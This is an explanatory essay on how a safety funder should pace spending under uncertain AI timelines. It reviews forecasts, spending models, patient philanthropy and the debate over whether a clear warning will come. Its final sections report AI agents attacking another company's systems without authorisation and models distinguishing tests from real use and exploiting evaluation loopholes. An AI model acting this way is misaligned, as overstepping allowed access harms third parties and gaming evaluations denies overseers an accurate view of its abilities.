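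Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts as commercially sensitive, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. A sceptic of a rapid intelligence explosion complained that the report left out too much. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

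Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the revisions were in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also argued that the METR report shouldn't have surprised anyone who believed what AI companies had been saying about their own progress, and that much of the revision should have come months earlier. If he is right, part of November's jump happened because forecasters were late to accept old evidence, and the outlook changed less that month than their forecasts did.

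Larger groups have revised their forecasts too. Ord cites surveys in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The predicted waits fell by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the middle 80% of the combined forecast still ranged from years to centuries. Ord also notes that the average predicted wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. All these figures predate the METR report, so they don't show whether it changed these groups' forecasts.

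### What following Kokotajlo would have meant

Suppose the foundation had started its 100 researcher-years in April 2025, treated the year in the scenario's title as its deadline, and at each revision divided the remaining researcher-years by the time left. The 2026 dates are Kokotajlo's medians for an automated coder, except the last, which is the group's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

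| From | Deadline | Researchers employed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | End of 2027 | 36 |
| January 2026 | End of 2029 | 18 |
| April 2026 | Middle of 2028 | 30 |
| November 2026 | End of 2027 | 44 |

The foundation lets half its staff go in January, starts rehiring in April, and in November returns to its original deadline. By then it has done 50 researcher-years of work. If it had ignored every revision and kept 36 people, it would have done 59 and avoided the dismissals. This comparison relies on hindsight, though. If the forecasts had kept moving later and the foundation had ignored them, it would have run out of researcher-years at the end of 2027 with AI still years away.

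The table also assumes that the foundation can find 14 good researchers as soon as a forecast changes. If recruitment takes six months, the people it started looking for in April would arrive in October, just before the next revision, and its response to every other forecast would be just as late.

### How far to let forecasts count

Even so, the foundation needs forecasts. The first term in both of Cotton-Barratt's models is a ratio of probabilities, and anyone who refuses to estimate it still assumes a value for it when they decide how to divide the work. If the chance of arrival within five years rises from one in five to one in two, that ratio goes from 0.25 to 1, and work on early AI becomes four times as valuable relative to work on late AI. The foundation should therefore revise its plan when the evidence changes substantially.

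One forecaster's change of mind is weaker evidence than that. Suppose the foundation gives one-third weight to people who think transformative AI is 90% likely within five years and two-thirds weight to Ord's estimate of 20%, which makes its own estimate about 43%. A five-year project then has to be nearly 1.8 times as good as one that produces results immediately, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's estimate alone. The foundation should therefore turn down some long projects it would have accepted before, but a book expected to achieve twice as much as the alternatives is still worth starting.

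Projects already under way need a different calculation. A five-year doctoral programme in its fourth year has about a year left, so the relevant figure is the chance that AI arrives within that year, even if the five-year forecast has changed a lot. The short time remaining is a reason to continue, whereas the money and time already spent are not. New forecasts should therefore affect which projects the foundation starts more than which it finishes, and they are a poor reason to dismiss experienced people whom it may need again in a few months.

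Mowshowitz would reject a plan that would take too long if the decisive events came in 2027, and also one that has no fallback if they come later. He says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, which is why he wants more time. Few single projects could meet both requirements, but a foundation could by paying some people to work on measures that could take effect within months, including ways to slow development, and others to do work that will matter in the 2030s. How fast it should spend its total budget is a separate calculation.

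## Models of how fast to spend

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so a foundation may still be holding most of its money when it does, or may run out years too soon. In October 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model for the Center on Long-Term Risk that searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. The model compares spending in different years, unlike Cotton-Barratt's models, which compare work aimed at AI arriving early with work aimed at AI arriving late.

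Cook and Corlouer imagined a single funder in charge of all the money that effective altruists had set aside for AI risk, which they put at about $4 billion. They tentatively concluded that the funder should spend at least 5% of its capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35%. They estimated that effective altruists were spending at most 3%.

### From money to a chance of success

The funder has money *M* and each year spends some of it on research ($x_R$) and some on influence ($x_I$). Research means anything that would help people make AI safe if they fully controlled it, including technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence means a say in how companies develop AI, whether through personal contacts or legislation. Money that the funder doesn't spend grows at a rate *r*:

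$$\frac{dM}{dt}=rM-x_R-x_I$$

Spending adds to a stock of research *R* and a stock of influence *I*. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks change like this:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=x_R^{0.3}-0.03R\qquad\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=c\,x_I^{0.2}\,I^{0.3}-0.25I$$

The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns. If the funder doubles its research spending in a year, it gets only 1.23 times as much new research. A sum spread evenly over ten years therefore buys five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year, before interest or decay. This gives the funder a strong reason to avoid bursts of spending.

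The terms with minus signs represent decay. Research slowly becomes less relevant as AI changes. Influence has a half-life of under three years because the companies the funder influences may lose their lead. The factor *c* represents competition for influence. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

The two stocks combine into *preparedness*, *S*:

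$$S=\left(\gamma R^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *γ* is the relative importance of research, and *ρ* measures how easily research and influence can replace each other. If *ρ* is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If *ρ* is far below zero, the scarcer of the two limits what the other can achieve. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought that the problem was mainly technical but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

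If AI arrives at time *t*, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

$S_0$ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Cook and Corlouer tried three levels of difficulty. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. One more unit of preparedness would have raised those chances to 29%, 10.9% and 4.2%. To reach an even chance, the funder needs between five and six more units in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

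The last step averages over arrival dates, where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AI arriving at time *t*:

$$U=\int_0^{\infty}p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt$$

The final factor discounts later successes by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might happen first and make the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest *U*, though it isn't guaranteed to find it. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he thought about each of his guesses for at least five minutes, and about some for only five minutes.

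### The recommended rates

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The gain is how much better the best schedule does than spending a constant 2% on research and 2% on influence.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
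| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 6–8% (gain 5.85%) | 5–9% (gain 1.55%) |

The gains are proportional, so if the constant schedule gave a 20% chance of success, a gain of 39.3% would raise it to about 28%, and a gain of 1.55% to only 20.3%. The constant schedule does almost as well as the best one when AI is hard to make safe and likely to arrive late, probably because the funder then starts so far down the flat part of the curve that no schedule it can afford makes much difference.

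Two of the hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give conflicting figures. They put the spending rate for a 2040 median at about 8% in one sentence and 6% in another, and for a 2050 median they give about 5%, 6.5% and 9%. All of these exceed the 3% they thought the community was spending. But the rate falls with the later median if the right figures are 8% and 5%, and rises if they are 6% and 9%, so we can't tell from the hard cases how a funder should respond to later timelines. Cook and Corlouer also put the gain in the medium case with a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in their table.

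A funder who doesn't know the difficulty or the date can't pick a cell from the table. To address this, Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random repeatedly and looked for spending rates that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. He called these results preliminary because he had used few samples. They support spending a constant share, only slightly above the 4% that the table uses for comparison.

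Our foundation's 100 researcher-years don't grow, so if it used 12% of what was left each year, it would have used 47 by the end of year 5, close to the 50 under the constant schedule. At 5% a year it would have used 23, and at 35% it would have used 88.

Cook and Corlouer also tested a rule of spending exactly what the funder's investments earn. They assumed that growth in the community's money would slow from 20% a year to 8.5%, so a funder with $4 billion would at first spend $800 million a year and eventually $340 million. The best schedule was usually only 5–15% better than this rule.

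### What raises or lowers the rate

A higher discount rate favours earlier spending. At 2% a year, a success in 2100 is worth 21% as much as one in 2022. At 0.5% it is worth 68%, and at 5% only 2%.

Slower investment growth lowers the recommended spending rate, even though high investment returns are usually a reason to save. This is probably because each year's spending has diminishing returns, which favours spending similar amounts every year. A funder whose money grows by 20% a year can spend 20% of it each year without becoming poorer, but only 5% if it grows by 5%.

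Cook and Corlouer also varied how past research affects the cost of new research. They found that the funder should spend faster if past research makes new research cheaper, for example by splitting the problem into parts that people can work on separately. They found the same if past research makes new research more expensive because progress comes to depend on a few bottlenecks. They had no explanation for the second result, but it may come from the test itself. With a stock of 100 units, the setting for bottlenecked research immediately makes new research ten times more expensive, so it changes the present cost as well as the trend. Either way, the model has nothing like Ord's serial depth, in which each stage takes a fixed time however much anyone spends.

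A funder who expects AI soon should save only in unusual conditions. In one example, the chance of success is 0.1% if AI arrives this year, but several decades of preparation could raise it steeply, and the discount rate is low. The funder then does best by giving up on early arrival and saving for a later one, which it can affect. In another example, the funder expects AI late but should buy influence now, because influence is essential and will soon become expensive.

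Cook and Corlouer built a second model around capacity, such as skills, people and trust, instead of money. The funder can let capacity grow or use it up on direct work, which loses about 40% of its value each year. The best rate of use is at most about 3% of capacity a year if the median arrival date for AI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. The heaviest use comes after the most likely arrival date, because Cook assumed that capacity was growing by 40% a year, faster than the chance of a later arrival falls. The results are also sensitive to the chance of AI arriving in the first few years, which is very low in the model. On these assumptions, an organisation should mostly train people, even while the funder in the first model spends quickly.

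### Why expecting a warning can raise early spending

None of the results in the table include a warning. When Cook and Corlouer added one, which they called a fire alarm, the funder learned exactly when AI would arrive and could spend some of its remaining money before then. A six-month warning with 10% of the money available improved the result by 36%, and a one-year warning with 20% available improved it by 56%.

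They were surprised to find that the funder should also spend more *before* the warning. One explanation is the S-shaped curve. In the medium case, an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points when that chance is 10%, but by 2.1 points when it is 30%. If last-minute spending will move the funder up the curve, each unit bought beforehand is worth more. They also assumed that earlier research speeds up last-minute research, which goes 1.23 times as fast with twice as much research to build on.

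This result is fragile. In Cook's later random runs, money was as productive after the warning as before it, and he expected that removing the warning would *raise* the best spending rate. The two results are compatible if a warning is a reason to save when money will still be effective in an emergency, and a reason to spend on preparation when it won't.

One reader pointed out that the equations for the warning period also have a flaw, because their results depend on the unit of money. Cook meant research to be less productive then, so he raised spending to the power of 0.05 instead of 0.3. For spending of $100 million a year, this makes research about a third as productive as usual if the amount is entered as 100 million, but almost twice as productive if it is entered as 0.1 billion. The main table isn't affected because it assumes no warning, but the gains of 36% and 56% are less reliable.

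The length of the warning partly depends on developers. Cook based his six months on a guess about how far a less careful company would be behind a leader that was holding back a dangerous system. Bostrom (2026) models when to launch superintelligence and finds that it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Such a pause would give funders time to spend their savings if rivals paused too.

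### Money and timelines since 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, held $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as effective altruism's wealth, and lost it when FTX collapsed. Cook and Corlouer had already calculated that halving the money for AI risk would lower *U* from 0.317 to 0.219. This 31% loss is larger than the gain from better timing in most of the table. A poorer funder should also spend a smaller share of its money, because it has to save before it can reach the steep part of the curve.

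Earlier timelines have the opposite effect. Cook took his default dates from Metaculus, where the median forecast for AGI in October 2022 was 2040. Ord's median of 2038 is close to that, but it is now 12 years away, while the Metaculus median was 18 years away. Even the first column, which gave the funder eight years before the median date, is too late for people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Small changes in a forecast matter much less. In a later run of the model, the funder was unsure whether the median was 2027 or 2039, and shifting its confidence between them by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain.

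New money has also appeared or is on its way. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit funding platform, estimated that safety spending was in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year and predicted that billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available. The 2022 model handles sudden increases like this badly because it assumes that money grows smoothly. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady flow of new funders and doubted that it would change their advice much. They thought a bigger weakness was that the model ignores research other people pay for. This omission matters more now that most safety papers come from researchers with no known link to the early field.

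### Patient philanthropy

Earlier work on the timing of donations had mostly favoured saving. The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of *patient philanthropy*, which means investing money now so that it does more good much later, perhaps in another generation. His two main reasons are that the money grows and that later donors will know more about how to use it (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*). He thinks these advantages outweigh risks such as financial losses and changes in society's values.

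*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* calculates that $10 billion growing at 7% a year becomes $8.68 trillion after 100 years. But the post points out that poor people who were given the money now could invest it themselves and end up with the same sum.

A more basic problem for a donor worried about AI is that there may be no later period in which to give. Suppose money is useless once transformative AI arrives. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, a donor who waits five years turns $1 million into $1.28 million. With Ord's one in five chance that AI arrives first, the expected amount still useful is $1.02 million, so the donor roughly breaks even. If the chance is one in two, the expected amount falls to $640,000. At those odds, waiting makes sense only if the donor expects to learn a great deal or to earn much more than 5%.

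### When other funders react

Cook and Corlouer's model has a single funder who decides how much everyone spends, but a real foundation has to allow for how others will respond. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) studies a donor whose fellow funders are less patient, and Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) treats the problem as a game. In the simplest versions of the game, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

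Suppose two foundations have $100 million each. The patient one wants half of the combined $200 million spent early, and the impatient one wants three-quarters spent early. If each divides its own money that way, $125 million goes out early and $75 million late. The patient foundation thinks this is too fast, so it moves money to the later period, and the impatient one responds by moving money to the earlier period. They stop only when the patient foundation spends everything late and the impatient one spends everything early, which splits the combined spending evenly between the two periods. Trammell also finds that impatient funders have a first-mover advantage, because they can spend their money early knowing that patient ones will still be there to pay for later work.

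The rate at which a foundation should spend therefore depends on how fast other funders are spending, and can differ from the ideal rate for the community as a whole. If the ideal is 10% a year and the other funders are spending 3%, the foundation should spend more than 10%. It should save if they are already spending too quickly, even if it agrees with them about when AI will arrive.

AI companies also react to what funders do. They pay for some safety research themselves, because a model that harms customers loses them sales and invites lawsuits. If a foundation pays for that research first, a company can spend the money it saves on making its models more capable. This is less of a problem for work that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as ways to verify a treaty. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that spending large amounts on AI risk could also draw attention to AI and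 speed up its development, but in their model the arrival date doesn't depend on what the funder does. A game that included all these reactions would be more realistic, but it would soon become too complicated to solve.

### Saving for an intelligence explosion

In 2026 MacAskill made a new version of the argument for patience, designed for short timelines. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he tells his colleague Tom Davidson that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow by perhaps 10 to 100 times. He argues that they should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, and that AGI isn't a deadline for spending.

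A draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better. Counting from August 2026, when Manifund replied, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is 9–15%. MacAskill's rate is below any in Cook and Corlouer's table, while Manifund's is well within its range.

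Manifund's main objection to waiting is that other donors own AI shares too. Suppose a donor could provide half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, other donors may be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be only about 1% of the total. If a donor's effect depends on their share of the total, they gain from waiting only if their money grows faster than total giving. Manifund also argues that new organisations need time to grow and that donors need practice at giving away large sums. Manifund distributes donations, so it has an interest in people giving now, but these arguments don't depend on that interest.

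MacAskill still wants donors to give now. He sees good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he thinks the best use of money is often to spend it now on making larger and more effective giving possible later. Manifund replies that most ordinary grants already do this. According to a comment on the forum copy of Manifund's post, Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. *We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal for bolder funding, argues that the 2026 elections will shape what candidates run on in 2028, so money that arrives later will miss the chance to influence those platforms.

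Much of this dispute is about whether money will still be useful once AGI exists. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Dickens, 2021) models a funder who gets some benefit from any capital left when AGI arrives. In an earlier draft, the funder got no such benefit and spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Cook later wrote in a forum comment that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, which favours giving more aggressively. MacAskill's much lower spending rate depends on capital staying useful, at least during the intelligence explosion itself.

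A newer model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, leaves out investment returns. A donor who knew when AI would arrive would give the same amount every year until then, and a donor who doesn't know averages those plans, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives after five years and an 80% chance that it arrives after twelve. Our foundation would use 10.7 researcher-years a year for the first five years (0.2 × 100/5 + 0.8 × 100/12). If AI hadn't arrived by then, the foundation would spread the remaining 47 over the next seven years, at 6.7 a year. The post advises donors to recalculate before each donation, because the odds change even after a year in which AI doesn't arrive. One commenter, Peter McCluskey, said that his giving depends heavily on his expectation that other people will give more as they become richer, which the model also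 leaves out.

### How much a whole society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how much of a country's income should go to the problem, rather than how philanthropists should divide the money they have. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to save one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP.

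In his model, a society spends a share *s* of its income each year for *T* years, and then either becomes extinct or survives. The risk of extinction is

$$\delta=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, sets both *φ* and *ξ* at one half, and gives society ten years. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP if the model counts an equal number of future people as well as those alive today.

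In Jones's model, the best spending rate is 16.9% of GDP a year with five years to prepare and 10.2% with twenty. A nearer deadline therefore raises the annual rate, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, but lowers total spending from about two years' GDP to less than one. Jones keeps the rate the same throughout each period, so his model can't show whether to spend more at the beginning or the end.

Jones's inputs are very uncertain. He ran the model ten million times, with a risk of anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for the effect of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure. Even 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, hundreds of times the safety spending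 estimated in Manifund's talk. The existing field couldn't absorb that much quickly.

Jones and Cook also make very different assumptions about how much money can achieve. In Cook and Corlouer's model, raising starting funds from $4 million to $4 billion increases the discounted chance of success from about 3% to 32%. In Jones's baseline, $4 billion removes about one ten-thousandth of the risk that spending can affect and lowers the chance of extinction by roughly one in two million. Jones may underestimate the effect of the first few billion dollars, since a small field can choose its best projects first. Cook was guessing how far a few thousand researchers could change the outcome, and his guess may be too high. Neither had data on how much a dollar of safety work reduces the risk.

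## Whether there will be a clear warning in time

A plan that ties safety work to a milestone succeeds only if people recognize the milestone when it arrives, still have enough time to do the work, and act. A foundation can control its own response, but not the responses of the governments and AI companies that would have to carry out many of the measures it might propose.

### Smoke without an alarm

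Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) that people who wait for an agreed sign will wait too long. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. On Yudkowsky's reading, nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays outwardly calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

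He thinks a fire alarm removes this embarrassment. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so it becomes *common knowledge* that leaving is acceptable. He expected plenty of signs that AGI was coming, but none that would make it common knowledge that acting on them was acceptable.

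Part of Yudkowsky's reason is that an impressive result always has two explanations. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned both that AI had advanced and that chess needed less general intelligence than many had thought. The feats AI achieves first tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most, so a sceptic can usually say that the task was easy. Leading researchers had also written that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once a system seemed intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought this amounted to waiting for AGI itself. Years later, a reader asked under the essay whether ChatGPT, which did seem intelligent in conversation, was AGI. People still disagree about how near AGI is, as Yudkowsky predicted, but he was too quick to equate good conversation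 with having built AGI.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a sign would come early. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, so everyone else has even less warning than Wright and Fermi had. Two famous errors don't show how often experts are surprised, and Yudkowsky granted that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. But he argued that experts felt just as sure when a breakthrough was near.

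Another reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before each roll, including the last, the expected wait is still 20 rolls. The comparison fits Hanson's case of a single missing discovery, but if progress comes in smaller steps, researchers can see themselves getting closer.

Yudkowsky once tested how well experts could predict AI progress two years ahead. After most members of a conference panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that AI wouldn't score 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result at the time was 50–60%, and within a few months another system reached about 70%.

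Surveys gave him a similar impression. In 2017 Grace and colleagues reported that AI researchers saw an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation within 121 years, while a random subset, asked about every *task*, said 44 years. A commenter suggested that the first group gave later dates because they had just estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked would not provide a reliable warning.

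### Alarms that people build

Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even fires don't have alarms of the kind Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats despite both smoke and a ringing alarm. Ten people died when a Woolworths store burned in 1979, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers there were apparently unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals, though Grace wasn't sure how well the evidence supported that explanation.

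Grace thought groups usually respond to danger gradually. In a fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each person who leaves makes leaving less embarrassing for the next. Concern about the ozone layer grew in this way. A few worried people investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Grace expected concern about AI to build in the same way, but more slowly than it should, because people dislike looking afraid. She admitted that this process was not obviously adequate.

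Yudkowsky and Grace therefore give different advice. Yudkowsky asks people who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone on Earth agreed on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, they are worried about other people's opinions, not the date. He advises anyone who still intends to work on the problem later to spend a couple of hours every six months coming up with the best plan they can and publishing it, so that they don't get used to saying "later". Grace advises people to keep reading the evidence and to correct for the bias towards calm. She doesn't think that someone with good reasons to do nothing should start work merely because there will be no clear warning.

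Her most useful point for a foundation is that people can build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the bell rings largely because the university made a rule that they must, and it wrote that rule when there was no fire and no reason to fear looking scared. The foundation can likewise choose a test and a score now, and commit to hiring when a model reaches that score. It can do this without anyone else agreeing that AGI is near. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to laws, treaties and joint pauses, which do need that agreement.

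### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, or that do harm and are hard to remove, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *evidence dilemma*.

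Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real and, if it is real, a 30% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $6 billion a year. A rule that prevents all of it for $3 billion a year is worth adopting at once, even though the danger is probably not real. But if the rule prevents only 40% of the damage, it saves $2.4 billion a year, which is less than it costs. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when officials don't know what would work than when they only doubt the danger, provided they use the time to find out.

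The report shows how quickly the evidence goes out of date. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. It concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems without authorisation. OpenAI contained them, so that conclusion may have been correct, but a minister who read the report in the spring would hardly have expected such an attack by the summer.

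Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A foundation that waits for a test score before acting assumes that the test will reveal what the model can do.

### What the measurements showed

The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May,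 it could only put the horizon at 16 hours or more, because its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

The measure therefore gave years of warning but reached its limit just as the figures became most interesting. Estimates of the time left depend on which part of the trend a planner extends. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, about 3.4 doublings.

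| Period used for the trend | METR's doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at an 80% success rate, close to the middle row. A project that takes 18 months would be ready in time only on the slowest trend. The timing of a warning also depends on the required success rate. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could *reliably* do some programming tasks of about half an hour, when METR's 50% horizon for the best models was already several hours. Two foundations that both waited for "five-hour tasks" but required different success rates could have started more than a year apart.

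Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, came with much less warning. People can solve all the puzzles, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. These scores come from ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra also scored 99.9% on 3 September with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. If our foundation's milestone had been 90% on ARC-AGI-3, its staff could have disagreed that week about whether a model had reached it.

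This jump in scores looks like a surprise, but steady improvement can produce it. If each score is treated as a chance of success, the odds of success rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September, roughly tripling each month on average. Tripling the odds adds very little to a percentage score near zero but much more to one in the middle of the scale. Three scores from different models can't establish a trend, though, and in March only the first was available.

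Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests in its Capabilities Index, so the index doesn't depend on where any one test is most sensitive. The best score rose from 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or by about 12 and then 16 points a year. The index shows no jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3. But in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculated that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A planner who extended the earlier trend would have expected every later milestone too late, and could have discovered the change only from later scores. A smooth trend so far also doesn't rule out a change of pace in the future. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will stall before 2030, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds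 up AI research.

Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Outsiders can't check this. They also had to rely on Anthropic to tell them, on 30 November, that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that what matters is how much the best-informed people know, and it means that models will have a capability before public tests show it.

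### The response in 2026

According to OpenAI's August incident report, agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so even the developer missed the warning for a week.

That month, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies also made a public appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The reason they gave was the approach of automated AI research, not the attack, and they did not ask for a slowdown itself, only for the ability to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish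 common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He was trying to create the kind of shared warning that Yudkowsky said would never come by itself.

OpenAI's main response became public on 18 August, four weeks after the company traced the attack. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The company later said that it had stopped one type of training for two weeks and had restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that restart.

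Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, since no formal agreement kept any AI company from overtaking. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, but this would not have prevented the July attack, because the model involved was unreleased.

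On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours. That speed fits Grace's description of a room emptying, where the first person to stand up makes it easier for everyone else. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Four days later, ABC News observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that agreeing was the easy part.

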